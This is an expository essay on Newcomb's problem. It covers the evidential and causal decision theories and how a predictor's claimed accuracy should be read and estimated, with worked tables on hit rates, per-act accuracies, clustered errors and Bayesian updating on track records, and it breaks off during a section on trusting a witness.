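# Estimating a Predictor's Accuracy from Inside a Single Decision

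## The question and the thought experiment behind it

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its options will lead to. Some of the field's most disputed problems concern choices that somebody else has already forecast. In these problems, a predictor forecasts what a chooser will do and acts on that forecast, and the chooser must then decide without seeing it. The chooser has reason to ask how accurate the predictor is, as one might ask about a doctor or a weather service. The difficulty is that the chooser needs to know how likely the predictor is to be right about one particular choice by one particular person, while the available evidence usually comes from other people.

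The main example is Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment. The physicist William Newcomb invented it, and Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in a 1969 essay. Neal (2026) observes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that fifty-seven years of debate have not produced a consensus on how to choose in it.

### The two boxes

The chooser faces two boxes. The open one holds $1,000, and the closed one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take only the closed box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). The predictor has already forecast which the chooser will do. It put the million in the closed box if it forecast one-boxing and left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The chooser knows all of this except what the forecast was.

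The order of events matters a good deal, and Neal, a statistician, illustrates it with an imagined facility that has separate rooms. In the first room, the predictor examines the chooser, perhaps measuring height, weight and head size, and may also look up age or grades at school. The predictor then makes the forecast and either fills the closed box or leaves it empty. The chooser then enters a second room, with pencil and paper and ample time to think. The chooser may have considered the question before and may now come to a different view, but nobody can change the contents of the boxes any more, and nothing the chooser thinks in the second room can affect a forecast already made.

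The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* lays out the four possible results in a table of this form:

| | Forecast was one-boxing | Forecast was two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser takes the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Chooser takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Versions of the story differ on the predictor's record. Nozick gave no figure. His chooser has "enormous confidence" in the predictor because it has often correctly predicted the chooser's own past choices, and those of other people facing these same boxes, many of them similar to the chooser. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) turns this confidence into a history of being right 90 per cent of the time, so that it can be used in calculations. Some later versions keep only the evidence from other people. In the online essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*,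 the predictor is a superintelligence from another galaxy that has been right on each of 100 observed occasions, and everyone who took both boxes found the closed one empty. Other writers stipulate a number, often 90, 95 or 99 per cent.

### Credence, conditional probability and disposition

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone who thinks the closed box is as likely to be full as empty has a credence of 0.5 that it is full.

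The conditional probability of X given Y is the probability that X is true assuming Y is true. It equals the probability that both are true divided by the probability that Y is true. Suppose 40 of 100 people take one box, and the predictor had forecast one-boxing for 36 of those 40. Then the probability that the predictor forecast one-boxing, given that a person from this group one-boxes, is 36/40, or 0.9. We can't infer from a conditional probability alone whether one thing causes the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, that is some evidence that the second will too, even though the first toss doesn't influence the second.

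A disposition is a standing tendency to choose one way in a certain kind of situation. It is distinct from the choice itself, since a person with a strong tendency to take one box may still take both on a given occasion. Because the predictor works before the choice exists, it can at best detect the chooser's dispositions and other facts about the chooser that are already in place, whereas the people who keep the record judge each forecast by the act. Some philosophers have tried to use this distinction to reconcile the two camps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their proposal that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor comes along, even if one-boxing is not itself rational once the boxes are on the table. That advice comes too late for a chooser who is already in the second room.

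### Two rules for choosing

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose performance would be the best news. A follower of EDT supposes they have taken an act, considers what the world is then probably like, and rates the act by its average payoff under those probabilities. The rule comes from Richard Jeffrey's account of preference as conditional expected utility in his 1965 book *The Logic of Decision*. He returns to this account in a later chapter, *Decision*.

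Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the act that one expects to cause the best results, ignoring what the act merely indicates. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who compared the two theories in the 1970s, described the contrast as one between an act's news value and its efficacy. An act that is good news usually also helps to bring about the good result, as studying for an exam does. In Newcomb's problem, however, taking only the closed box is excellent news about its contents but has no effect on them.

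### What the predictor's accuracy does under EDT

Let R be the probability that the forecast is right, and assume for now that R is the same for people who take one box and people who take two. "Accuracy" can mean several other things, which can have different values, but the standard calculation requires this sense.

A chooser who one-boxes gets the million if the predictor was right and nothing otherwise. Under EDT, then, one-boxing is worth

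R × 1,000,000.

A chooser who two-boxes gets $1,000 if the predictor was right and $1,001,000 if the predictor was wrong. The $1,000 is there in both cases and the million only when the predictor made a mistake, so two-boxing is worth

1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000.

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when the first quantity is larger than the second. Collecting the terms in R gives 2,000,000 × R > 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005. The threshold is barely above one half because the sure $1,000 is so small compared with the million. If the open box held $100,000 instead, the threshold would be 0.55.

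Some values, worked from the same two formulas:

| R | One-boxing is worth | Two-boxing is worth | Difference in favour of one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $500,000 | $501,000 | −$1,000 |
| 0.51 | $510,000 | $491,000 | $19,000 |
| 0.60 | $600,000 | $401,000 | $199,000 |
| 0.90 | $900,000 | $101,000 | $799,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 | $979,000 |

Neal works through the case of R = 0.9, as do Schmidtz and Wright. The expected payoffs there are 900,000 for one-boxing and 101,000 for two-boxing, so R could fall a long way before the verdict changed. The table shows that a predictor only slightly better than a coin toss is enough to favor one-boxing. Nozick doubted that people would follow the argument that far. He presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the accuracy were only 0.6, and he thought it crucial that the predictor be almost certain to be right. Neal believes that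 many people would still one-box at 0.6. These guesses about what people would do at 0.6 don't affect the arithmetic. Anyone who accepts EDT, and whose credence that the forecast is right is 0.6 whichever act they suppose, should take one box.

### Why the accuracy drops out under CDT

A follower of CDT starts from the fact that the closed box is already full or already empty. Let p be the chooser's credence, before acting, that it is full. Taking only the closed box is then worth p × 1,000,000. Taking both is worth p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000, which simplifies to p × 1,000,000 + 1,000. The same p appears in both expressions because the act cannot change what is in the box, so two-boxing is better by exactly $1,000. R does not appear in either expression, and the difference stays the same whatever the chooser thinks of the predictor and however p changes during deliberation. Decision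 theorists say that two-boxing dominates one-boxing, meaning that it pays more in every possible state of the world, which here means whether the closed box is full or empty.

For the causal theorist, even certainty that the predictor is right makes no difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some theorists think one-boxing is clearly rational when the prediction is completely reliable, because they see the choice as one between $1,000,000 and $1,000. The causal theorist replies that someone who takes one box and gets the million would still have gotten $1,000 more by taking both.

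Schmidtz and Wright show how much depends on the way one draws the payoff table. One can head the columns "predictor is right" and "predictor is wrong" instead of using what the predictor forecast. One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 or $0, and two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000. The four results are the same as before, but now neither act is better in both columns, and it seems that one cannot choose without a probability for the first column. Followers of EDT want to get that probability from the predictor's record. Followers of CDT reply that the new columns hide a fact that is plain in the first table, which is that the money is there or not there regardless of what the chooser now does.

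The estimate of R therefore settles the choice for one theory but not for the other, at least in the standard case. In related problems where no act dominates, a follower of CDT has to assess how likely each forecast is. Predictors that simulate the chooser raise further complications. A person may also be drawn to causal reasoning without being sure of the causes. Schmidtz and Wright would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no bearing on the closed box. But the record would matter to them if they could not rule out some influence, and if they knew only that one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers roughly $100,000, they would then take one box.

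A convinced two-boxer can also use the estimate, though not to choose. In a 1972 letter to the philosopher David Lewis, Stalnaker (1980) remarked that someone who has made the rational choice in Newcomb's problem, which he took to be both boxes, should then be willing to bet that they will not get the million. Had they taken only the closed box, they should have bet that they would get it. He saw no reason for regret, because choosing differently would have changed the fair odds but not the facts. Setting those odds requires a value for R. If R is 0.9, the two-boxer should give odds of nine to one that the closed box is empty, and if it is 0.6, only three to two. People who disagree about how the predictor's accuracy should affect the choice can therefore still estimate it, well or badly.

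### One choice and other people's record

In the EDT calculation, R stood for both the share of correct forecasts that an outside observer would find in past cases and the chooser's own credence that the present forecast is right. EDT requires the second, because its probabilities must be the chooser's, conditional on the act and everything else the chooser knows. Neal treats a Newcomb problem as genuine only if the two are equal, so that nothing else the chooser knows should change their probability, given the act, that the forecast is correct. He notes that other writers often leave this condition unstated. It must be irrelevant, in his examples, that the chooser lives in Paris, has a headache, hated a course in decision theory, or feels an initial inclination to take one box but means to think some more.

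It would be easier to judge whether it is irrelevant if the chooser had a history with the predictor. Leslie (1991) describes a chooser who has faced Newcomb's problem twenty thousand times, each time deciding at the last moment and often as randomly as possible, and who has always found a note in the closed box signed "Professor Laplace". That person can look at their own results. Our chooser faces the boxes only once, has no earlier forecasts of their own behaviour to check, and has been given a figure drawn from other people. They also know a good deal about their own thinking that the figure doesn't reflect. What credence should they have that the forecast is right, supposing they take one box, and supposing they take two?

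The predictor in Newcomb's problem is sometimes said to be right 99 per cent of the time. Someone asked in a short internet forum post, "What is that conditional on?" The figure might be a base rate, meaning that the predictor predicts 99 people in 100 correctly. Or it might hold for any thoughts the chooser could have, as it would if the predictor had a complete model of the chooser and failed only through a random fault in one case out of a hundred.

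The gap between these readings can be large enough to reverse a decision. Suppose that 1,000 people have already faced the boxes and the predictor was right about 990 of them. In one history, the ten errors fell at random. In another, all ten errors were among 20 people who changed their minds late in their deliberations, and the predictor did no better than a coin toss with those 20, whether they took one box or both. A chooser who has just changed their mind for the second time, and who estimates R from people like them, would get 0.99 in the first history and 0.5 in the second, which is below the threshold at which EDT favours one-boxing. A chooser who has heard only the overall figure of 99 per cent cannot tell which history is true.

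## What a claim of accuracy can mean

Suppose that 1,000 people have faced the boxes, of whom 100 took one box and 900 took both. The predictor was right about 90 per cent of the people who took one box and 90 per cent of those who took both. The record then looks like this:

| | Forecast was one-boxing | Forecast was two-boxing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took one box | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Took both boxes | 90 | 810 | 900 |
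| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

It is fair to call this predictor 90 per cent accurate even though only half of its one-box forecasts come true. Both figures describe the same 1,000 people but have different denominators.

### Four ways of counting

The hit rate is the share of all forecasts that were correct. Here it is (90 + 810)/1,000, or 0.9.

Accuracy by act is the share of correct forecasts among people who made a given choice. This share is R1 = 90/100 for one-boxers and R2 = 810/900 for two-boxers. Both equal 0.9 in this table, but in general they can differ.

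Accuracy by prediction is the share of forecasts of a given kind that came true. The predictor forecast one-boxing for 180 people and 90 of them one-boxed, which gives 0.5. It forecast two-boxing for 820 people and 810 of them two-boxed, which gives 0.988.

Accuracy within a kind is any of these measures calculated only over people who share some trait, such as being under thirty or having studied philosophy. The table above does not list traits, so we cannot calculate this accuracy from it.

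The poor showing of the one-box forecasts comes from the mix of people. Two-boxers outnumber one-boxers by nine to one, so a mistake about one two-boxer in ten produces as many false one-box forecasts as there are true ones. Tests for rare diseases have the same feature, since most positive results can be false even when the test is a good one. If b is the share of people who one-box, the share of one-box forecasts that come true is

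R1 × b / (R1 × b + (1 − R2) × (1 − b)).

If R1 and R2 stay fixed at 0.9, the predictor's skill doesn't change, but this share falls from 0.9 when half of the people one-box to 0.5 when a tenth do and about 0.08 when only one in a hundred does.

A chooser who follows EDT needs accuracy by act, because they suppose that they take one box, or both, and need the probability of each forecast given that act. Schmidtz and Wright credit Jeffrey with giving such probabilities a place in the theory. He added a second table to the usual table of payoffs. It holds the probability of each state of the world given each act, and so includes the predictor's accuracy. Accuracy by prediction would matter more to whoever supplies the money, who would find that half of the $180 million in the closed boxes went to people who also took the extra thousand. A chooser who mistook this 0.5 for R1 would undervalue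 one-boxing by $400,000.

Descriptions of the predictor often don't specify which measure of accuracy is meant. In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, Nozick (1969) infers from a tally of correct predictions that the predictor is "almost certainly" right about the chooser. The tally suggests a hit rate, but the conclusion is about one person's choice, and a follower of EDT needs it to hold conditional on each act.

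### What EDT requires of R1 and R2

The calculation for EDT given earlier assumed that one-boxers and two-boxers are equally predictable. Without that assumption, R1 takes the place of R in the value of one-boxing, and R2 takes its place in the value of two-boxing. One-boxing is then worth more when

R1 × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − R2) × 1,000,000,

which simplifies to

R1 + R2 > 1.001.

R1 is the probability that the closed box is full if the chooser one-boxes, and 1 − R2 is the probability that it is full if they two-box. The difference is R1 + R2 − 1, and EDT recommends one-boxing when it exceeds 0.001, because the sure $1,000 is a thousandth of the million. If R1 + R2 is exactly 1, the closed box is equally likely to be full whether the chooser one-boxes or two-boxes, so the choice is no evidence about the forecast.

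Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, states the same condition using the average of two credences: the agent's credence that the prediction is correct given one act, and the credence that it is correct given the other. If r is the value of the small prize divided by the value of the large one, the average has to exceed (1 + r)/2, which is 0.5005 for the usual amounts. Lewis would take both boxes at any level of reliability. He used the threshold to show how little reliability it takes for the two conceptions of rationality to disagree. In his version, the "predictor" can be another person facing the same choice, and even such a poor replica of the chooser might be reliable enough.

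Because only the sum of the two accuracies matters, EDT can favor one-boxing even when one of them is below one half. If R1 is 0.2 and R2 is 0.9, four in five one-boxers find the closed box empty. But one-boxing is still worth $200,000 under EDT and two-boxing only $101,000, since only one two-boxer in ten finds the million.

Neal describes a 1992 experiment in which the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky offered 40 participants a Newcomb problem for points worth about a dollar. They told the participants that a computer program had predicted their choice, that 92 per cent of those who took only the closed box had found 250 points in it, and that 17 per cent of those who took both boxes had found them too. No such program existed, but the announcement clearly specified both figures, with R1 at 0.92 and R2 at 0.83, which add up to 1.75. The open box held 20 points, so r was 20/250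 and the sum needed to exceed only 1.08. The announcement did not include a hit rate, which could have been anything from 83 to 92 per cent depending on how many people chose each way. Since 65 per cent of these participants took one box, a program with the advertised skill would have predicted about 89 per cent of their choices correctly.

### A predictor that always says "two boxes"

A predictor that examines nobody and always forecasts two-boxing would correctly predict the choices of 900 of the 1,000 people in the first table.

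| | Predictor in the first table | Always "two boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| R1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| R2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Share of one-box forecasts that came true | 0.5 | none made |
| Share of two-box forecasts that came true | 0.988 | 0.9 |
| R1 + R2 | 1.8 | 1 |

The hit rates are identical, but if the predictor always says "two boxes", every closed box is empty. EDT then values one-boxing at $0 and two-boxing at $1,000, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes. A chooser who knew only that the predictor was right nine times in ten could not tell whether they faced Newcomb's problem or this one.

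The case is less artificial than it looks. Neal quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's recollection of first hearing the problem. Stalnaker thought it obvious that one should take both boxes, and he supposed that almost everyone would. He therefore saw no puzzle in a predictor being 90 per cent accurate, since it could achieve that by predicting two-boxing for everybody. He later accepted that he was wrong about how other people choose.

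How far R1 or R2 can differ from the hit rate depends on how people divide. If b is again the share who one-box, the hit rate equals b × R1 + (1 − b) × R2. When people divide evenly, this is the average of R1 and R2, so a hit rate of 0.9 means that R1 + R2 is 1.8, however the errors are split between the two groups. Nozick reported that people seemed to divide almost evenly on the problem, and in such a population the predictor that always predicts two-boxing would have a hit rate of only about 50 per cent.

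A hit rate can mislead when one choice is rare, because all the errors may concern people who made that choice. If there are enough errors to cover every one of those people, the predictor may have no skill. In the first table, the 100 errors are just enough to cover all 100 one-boxers. Had the hit rate been 99 per cent, there would have been only 10 errors, so R1 would have been at least 0.9 and R1 + R2 at least 1.9. EDT's condition is guaranteed to hold whenever the share of errors is less than 0.999 times the share of people who made the rarer choice. A claim about the hit rate is therefore much more useful if it comes with the number of people who took one box.

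### Levi's complaint and the usual reply

Isaac Levi raised the problem with hit rates in *Newcomb's many problems* (Levi 1978), which first appeared in 1975. He takes the statement that the predictor is highly accurate to mean that the overall probability of a correct prediction is close to 1. As Neal summarises the argument, this doesn't imply that R1 and R2, the quantities EDT needs, are both close to 1 if many more people choose one way than the other. Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem as usually stated has no determinate solution.

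Neal replies that it is natural to require high accuracy for one-boxers and two-boxers separately, since this reflects the predictor's skill and does not depend on how many people choose each way. A predictor that always says "two boxes" has no skill, and people who hear that a being can predict their choice surely do not imagine one that gives everybody the same answer. Most writers on the problem adopt the same reading when they use a single accuracy figure for both choices in their calculations.

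This is a good reply for someone setting a puzzle, who can stipulate that R1 and R2 are both 0.9 and so make the problem determinate for EDT. It is weaker for a chooser who has only heard somebody say that the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time. The chooser cannot stipulate the accuracies, so Levi's gap between the hit rate and the accuracies by act remains unless they know how the speaker arrived at the figure or roughly how many people take one box.

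### Wolpert and Benford's two games

*What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010) makes the related claim that Newcomb's problem is ambiguous between two games, and that the disagreement disappears once it is clear which game is being played. The paper analyzes the joint probability of the forecast and the choice, which can be built in two ways. One can specify the probability of each choice and then the probability of each forecast given that choice, or specify the probability of each forecast and then the probability of each choice given that forecast.

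Each approach has an imaginary spokesman. Fearful believes that the predictor fixes the probability of each forecast given each choice, and so fixes R1 and R2. Fearful then decides only how likely he is to take one box, and if R1 and R2 are high enough, he should take it for certain. Realist believes that the predictor fixes only the probability of each forecast. He then picks a probability for his own choice, which is the same whatever the forecast was, and he does best to take both boxes for certain.

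The two games conflict. In Realist's game, the forecast and the choice are statistically independent, so one-boxers and two-boxers find the million at the same rate. Those rates are R1 and 1 − R2, so R1 + R2 must equal 1. But if the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time about each group, the sum is 1.8. No one can therefore play both games at once, except in the limiting case where the choice is certain and one of the two accuracies concerns an act that never happens. Because almost any error rate produces such a conflict, Wolpert and Benford conclude that the predictor's accuracy, which so many earlier writers had discussed at length, is irrelevant.

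They show only that the incompatibility of the two games doesn't depend on how accurate the predictor is. The recommendation within Fearful's game does depend on it, as they acknowledge in another version of the paper, also called *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?*. There they write out the probability of a correct forecast given each act, and say that Fearful should take one box if both probabilities are large enough, which means that they add up to more than 1.001.

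Neal's more basic objection is that Realist's game is not a reading of Newcomb's problem, because the problem's defining feature is a predictor with some skill, and the predictor in Realist's game has none. The case for taking both boxes doesn't require such a game either. A two-boxer can accept that forecasts and choices are correlated while denying that the choice affects the forecast. Neal cites Lewis, who insists that a causal theorist weighs outcomes by unconditional credences about how the world stands, not by credences conditional on the act. These unconditional credences are the p in the earlier CDT calculation.

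Neal seems to be right about this. A two-boxer who offers nine-to-one odds that their own closed box is empty clearly believes that R2 is 0.9. They take both boxes without assuming, as Wolpert and Benford's Realist does, that the prediction is independent of their choice. But a form of independence is still possible, because a forecast can correlate with people's choices across a whole population and be independent of them within each part of it.

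### Two kinds of people

Neal gives an example of how this can happen without exotic technology. The predictor sorts people into kinds by whatever traits an examination can show, such as birthplace, height, brain size or whether they have taken a philosophy course. These traits need not cause anyone's choice. People with different traits only have to choose differently on average, which they do for almost any choice.

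Suppose that there are only two kinds. Kind A makes up 80 per cent of people, and 5 per cent of them take one box. Kind B makes up the other 20 per cent, and 55 per cent of them take one box. The predictor knows these figures and forecasts for each person whatever most people of that kind do. It therefore forecasts two-boxing for everyone in kind A and one-boxing for everyone in kind B. Out of 1,000 people:

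| | Forecast for all of them | Take one box | Take both boxes | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind A (800 people) | Two-boxing | 40 | 760 | 0.95 |
| Kind B (200 people) | One-boxing | 110 | 90 | 0.55 |
| Everyone | | 150 | 850 | 0.87 |

The predictor is right about 110 of the 150 one-boxers, those in kind B, so R1 is 0.733. It is right about 760 of the 850 two-boxers, those in kind A, so R2 is 0.894. The sum is about 1.63, well above EDT's threshold. Across the whole population, one-boxers average about $733,000 and two-boxers about $107,000.

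Within kind A, though, the predictor always predicts "two boxes", so R1 is 0 and R2 is 1. Every closed box is empty, including those of the 40 people who take only the closed box. Within kind B it always predicts "one box", so R1 is 1 and R2 is 0, and the 90 people who take both boxes all leave with $1,001,000. In both kinds R1 + R2 equals 1, and two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers. The large difference in the overall averages arises entirely because most one-boxers belong to kind B, whose boxes the predictor fills, and most two-boxers belong to kind A, whose boxes it leaves empty.

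Philosophers say that a fact screens off an act from a prediction if the act gives no further information about the prediction to someone who knows the fact. In this example, a person's kind screens off their act from the prediction, so a chooser who knows their own kind can't simply adopt the overall values of R1 and R2.

The example does not depend on the accuracies being unequal. Neal usually requires R1 and R2 to be equal, and the predictor can achieve this by leaving some forecasts to chance. If it forecasts one-boxing for everyone in kind B and for a random 13.9 per cent of people in kind A, both accuracies are 0.77, the highest equal figure possible with these two kinds. The hit rate falls from 87 to 77 per cent, because most of the people in kind A for whom the predictor now forecasts one-boxing take both boxes. The act and the forecast are still independent within each kind. For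 someone in kind A, the probability of a one-box forecast is 0.139 whatever they do, so R1 is 0.139, R2 is 0.861, and they add up to 1. A published accuracy of 77 per cent for both one-boxers and two-boxers would be true, but nobody could tell from it that the predictor cannot distinguish between two people of the same kind.

### Errors spread evenly and errors in clusters

A very different predictor could have the same hit rate as the one that goes by the majority of each kind. It would correctly work out what each person will do, but a faulty switch would then reverse a random 13 per cent of its forecasts, regardless of who the person is or what they choose. Applied to the same population, it would be right 87 per cent of the time on average.

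| | Goes by the majority of each kind | Perfect forecast, 13% reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, everyone | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| R1 and R2, everyone | 0.733 and 0.894 | 0.87 and 0.87 |
| R1 and R2, kind A | 0 and 1 | 0.87 and 0.87 |
| R1 and R2, kind B | 1 and 0 | 0.87 and 0.87 |
| R1 + R2 within either kind | 1 | 1.74 |

For the predictor with the faulty switch, the errors fall evenly over everyone. One may pick out the people in kind A, or the tall ones, or those who changed their minds twice, and as long as some of them take one box and some take both, R1 and R2 will be about 0.87 among them. Learning more about a person's traits does not make the figure any less applicable to them. (Accuracy by prediction still varies. In kind A, where one-boxers are rare, only about a quarter of this predictor's one-box forecasts would come true.)

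The predictor that goes by the majority is wrong about every one-boxer in kind A and every two-boxer in kind B, who choose differently from most of their kind, and about nobody else. We can identify these clusters of errors only after people have chosen. Errors might also cluster on a trait that is visible beforehand, such as indecision. A person with that trait could then know in advance that the predictor does badly with people like them.

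People who quote a single percentage usually don't say which of these patterns holds, and readers can't work it out from the percentage. But the percentage does limit how bad the clusters can be.

### How much a hit rate limits the clusters

Let R be the hit rate over everyone and let s be the share of people who belong to some kind. Out of N people there are (1 − R) × N errors in all. At worst, every one of them falls on members of that kind, of whom there are s × N. The share of its members about whom the predictor is wrong is then (1 − R)/s at most, so the hit rate within the kind is at least

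1 − (1 − R)/s.

If s is smaller than 1 − R, the formula gives a negative number, which means only that there are enough errors for the predictor to be wrong about every member of the kind. Some values:

| Share of people in the kind | Lowest possible hit rate within it, if R = 0.9 | If R = 0.99 | If R = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
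| 5% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 2% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

If a predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, it cannot do as badly as a coin toss on any kind of person that makes up more than 2 per cent of people. The history described earlier, in which all 10 errors in 1,000 forecasts fell among 20 people who changed their minds late, is exactly at this limit. The same limit applies to the combined size of any non-overlapping kinds on which the predictor does no better than a coin toss, because together they form one larger kind on which it also does no better.

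Neal makes a similar point informally. If the predictor is 90 per cent accurate, a chooser might reason that they have a characteristic, shared by less than 10 per cent of people, that makes the predictor's success with others irrelevant to them. At 99.99 per cent, it is harder to believe that one belongs to a special 0.01 per cent. His figures match the formula if "irrelevant" means that the predictor might be wrong about everyone with the characteristic. If it means that the predictor does no better than a coin toss on them, the group can be twice as large. The argument covers only the people already counted, so it does not settle what their record shows about the next person.

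Another of Neal's examples shows that a predictor can reach this limit while its accuracy by act is high. A tenth of people belong to a kind in which 40 per cent take one box, and everyone else takes both. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for a random 94.1 per cent of people in the kind and two-boxing for everyone else. R1 and R2 are both 0.941, yet the predictor is right about only 41 per cent of people in the kind. That is the lowest hit rate possible under the formula for a tenth of the population when R is 0.941, because all the predictor's errors fall within the kind.

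### Why a high hit rate within a kind is not enough

The limit may offer false reassurance to people in a large enough kind, because it applies to the hit rate, and a hit rate can mislead about a kind just as it can about a whole population. In Neal's example of two kinds, the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone in kind A. It is right for 95 per cent of them, but R1 is zero.

The same can happen when a predictor has a much better record. Suppose that 50 people in 1,000 have read a book on decision theory, that 45 of these readers take both boxes, and that the predictor forecasts two-boxing for every reader. It is then wrong about the five readers who take one box. If it makes only five more errors among the other 950 people, its hit rate is 99 per cent overall and 90 per cent among readers, but every reader who takes only one box will find it empty.

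To rule this out, one can apply the limit to a narrower group, people who share a trait and made the same choice. The five readers who one-boxed are 0.5 per cent of people, so a predictor with a hit rate of 99 per cent may be wrong about all of them. If readers who one-box made up 3 per cent of people, R1 among readers would have to be at least 1 − 0.01/0.03, or about 0.67. The hit rate guarantees that R1 + R2 exceeds 1.001 within a kind only when the share of errors is less than 0.999 times the share of people who belong to the kind and make its rarer choice. This is the condition given above for the whole population, applied to one part of it, and it is harder to satisfy because the groups are smaller.

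However accurate a predictor is overall, one can define a kind of person for whom the difficulty remains. The predictor cannot distinguish between people who are alike in everything it examined, so it must either give them all the same forecast or choose each forecast at random with the same probabilities. If some of these people take one box and others take both, their acts and forecasts are independent, and R1 + R2 equals 1 among them. The predictor can have a high hit rate within such a group only if nearly everyone in it makes the same choice.

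This applies even to a predictor that knows people's dispositions perfectly. Neal imagines that everyone leaves the choice to chance, half of them taking one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell who belongs to which half and forecasts each person's likelier act. It is right about 80 per cent of one-boxers, 80 per cent of two-boxers and 80 per cent of each half. But in the half inclined to take one box, every closed box is full, so the fifth who happen to take both leave with $1,001,000.

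## How to update on a stated accuracy or a track record

In the examples so far, the predictor's accuracies were known. More often, a chooser would have a track record, or someone's report of one, and would have to estimate how likely the present forecast is to be right. The usual method is Bayesian updating. The chooser starts with a credence in each hypothesis about the predictor (the prior), multiplies it by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

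### From a count to a credence

Suppose that one-boxers and two-boxers are equally predictable, so that a single accuracy, R, describes the predictor. A chooser who knows nothing about R might start with a uniform prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chooser then learns that the predictor has been right about 100 people out of 100. The probability of this record would be 0.99^100, or about 0.37, if R were 0.99, but less than 0.00003 if R were 0.9. The chooser's credence therefore shifts towards high values of R, and the average of R, weighted by the new credences, becomes 101/102, or about 0.990. This average is also the chooser's credence that the next forecast will be right, if the next case is like the earlier ones.

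With a uniform prior, the chooser's average estimate of the predictor's accuracy after any record is (hits + 1)/(forecasts + 2), as if the record included one extra hit and one extra miss.

| Record | Share correct | Average value of R |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.833 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.90 | 0.892 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.899 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.917 |
| 100 of 100 | 1.00 | 0.990 |

Someone who hears only that the predictor is "90 per cent accurate" doesn't know which of the first three rows applies. This makes little difference for EDT, since the expected payoffs depend only on the average. But the average doesn't show how uncertain the chooser should be about R. After 100 correct predictions out of 100, the chooser should still have a credence of 0.36 that R is below 0.99. No finite record brings the average to 1. Neal leaves perfect predictors out of his analysis partly because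 he can't see how a participant could be certain of facing one.

A uniform prior favours the predictor, because it treats an R of 0.95 as just as likely as an R of 0.55. A more sceptical chooser might begin as if they had already seen 30 hits and 20 misses, which gives an average of 0.6. Ten hits in a row would raise this only to 0.67, and a hundred to 0.87.

### Counting one-boxers and two-boxers separately

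EDT uses R1 and R2 separately, so the chooser should split the record by act. Suppose the predictor was right about all of the 100 people, of whom 95 two-boxed and 5 one-boxed. With a separate uniform prior for each accuracy, the posterior mean is 96/97, or 0.990, for R2 but only 6/7, or 0.857, for R1. Under EDT, one-boxing is then worth about $857,000 and two-boxing about $11,300. Applying the pooled figure of 101/102 to both acts would overvalue one-boxing by about $133,000, but the chooser would still make the same choice.

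The five one-boxers are weak evidence about the exact value of R1 but very strong evidence that the predictor isn't guessing blindly. A blind guesser would have the best chance of matching this record if it predicted one-boxing at random 5 per cent of the time, and even then its chance of being right about all 100 people would be about one in 420 million.

If all 100 people had taken both boxes, the chooser would have no such evidence. A flawless predictor would certainly have produced this record, but so would one that always predicts "two boxes". Since the record is equally probable under both hypotheses, it doesn't change their relative odds, and neither would a million more two-boxers. A single correctly predicted one-boxer would rule out the second predictor.

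With separate uniform priors, R1 stays at 0.5 after a record like this, so EDT values one-boxing at $500,000, a figure that comes entirely from the prior. Success with two-boxers should arguably raise R1, because someone who reads people well would probably read one-boxers well too. But it should arguably lower R1 if the predictor has a strong tendency to say "two boxes", which would work well with two-boxers and badly with everyone else. The record can't settle which argument is right. Even so, if the only candidates are flawless skill and the fixed guess, EDT recommends one-boxing whenever the chooser's credence in skill exceeds one in a thousand.

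### Missing cases

These calculations also assume that the record is complete. Suppose the owner of the boxes publishes every hit and suppresses every miss. A hundred published hits would then eventually accumulate for any R above zero, so a chooser who doesn't know how many forecasts were made should keep the same beliefs about R as before.

Partial suppression can mislead too. If the owner publishes misses a tenth as often as hits, a predictor that tosses a coin will appear to be right 91 per cent of the time. In general, the published odds of a hit are the true odds multiplied by the fraction of hits published and divided by the fraction of misses published. Knowing how many people faced the boxes puts a limit on the number of misses. If 120 people did and the owner has published 100 hits, there were at most 20 misses, and the average value of R is at least 101/122, or 0.83.

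A record can also look impressive because somebody picked it out from many others. If 1,000 people each forecast ten choices by tossing a coin, about one will be right every time, and an audience may hear only about that person. This could plausibly explain ten hits in a row but not a hundred, which would take about 10^30 coin-tossers. A long run does not, however, make it any less likely that someone has removed the misses.

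### Relying on a witness

A chooser who has not seen the forecasts must also estimate how reliable the source is. Suppose a witness says the predictor was right about 100 people out of 100, and the chooser thinks the witness is honest with probability 0.9. Suppose the chooser also thinks a dishonest witness would claim a perfect record whatever had happened.

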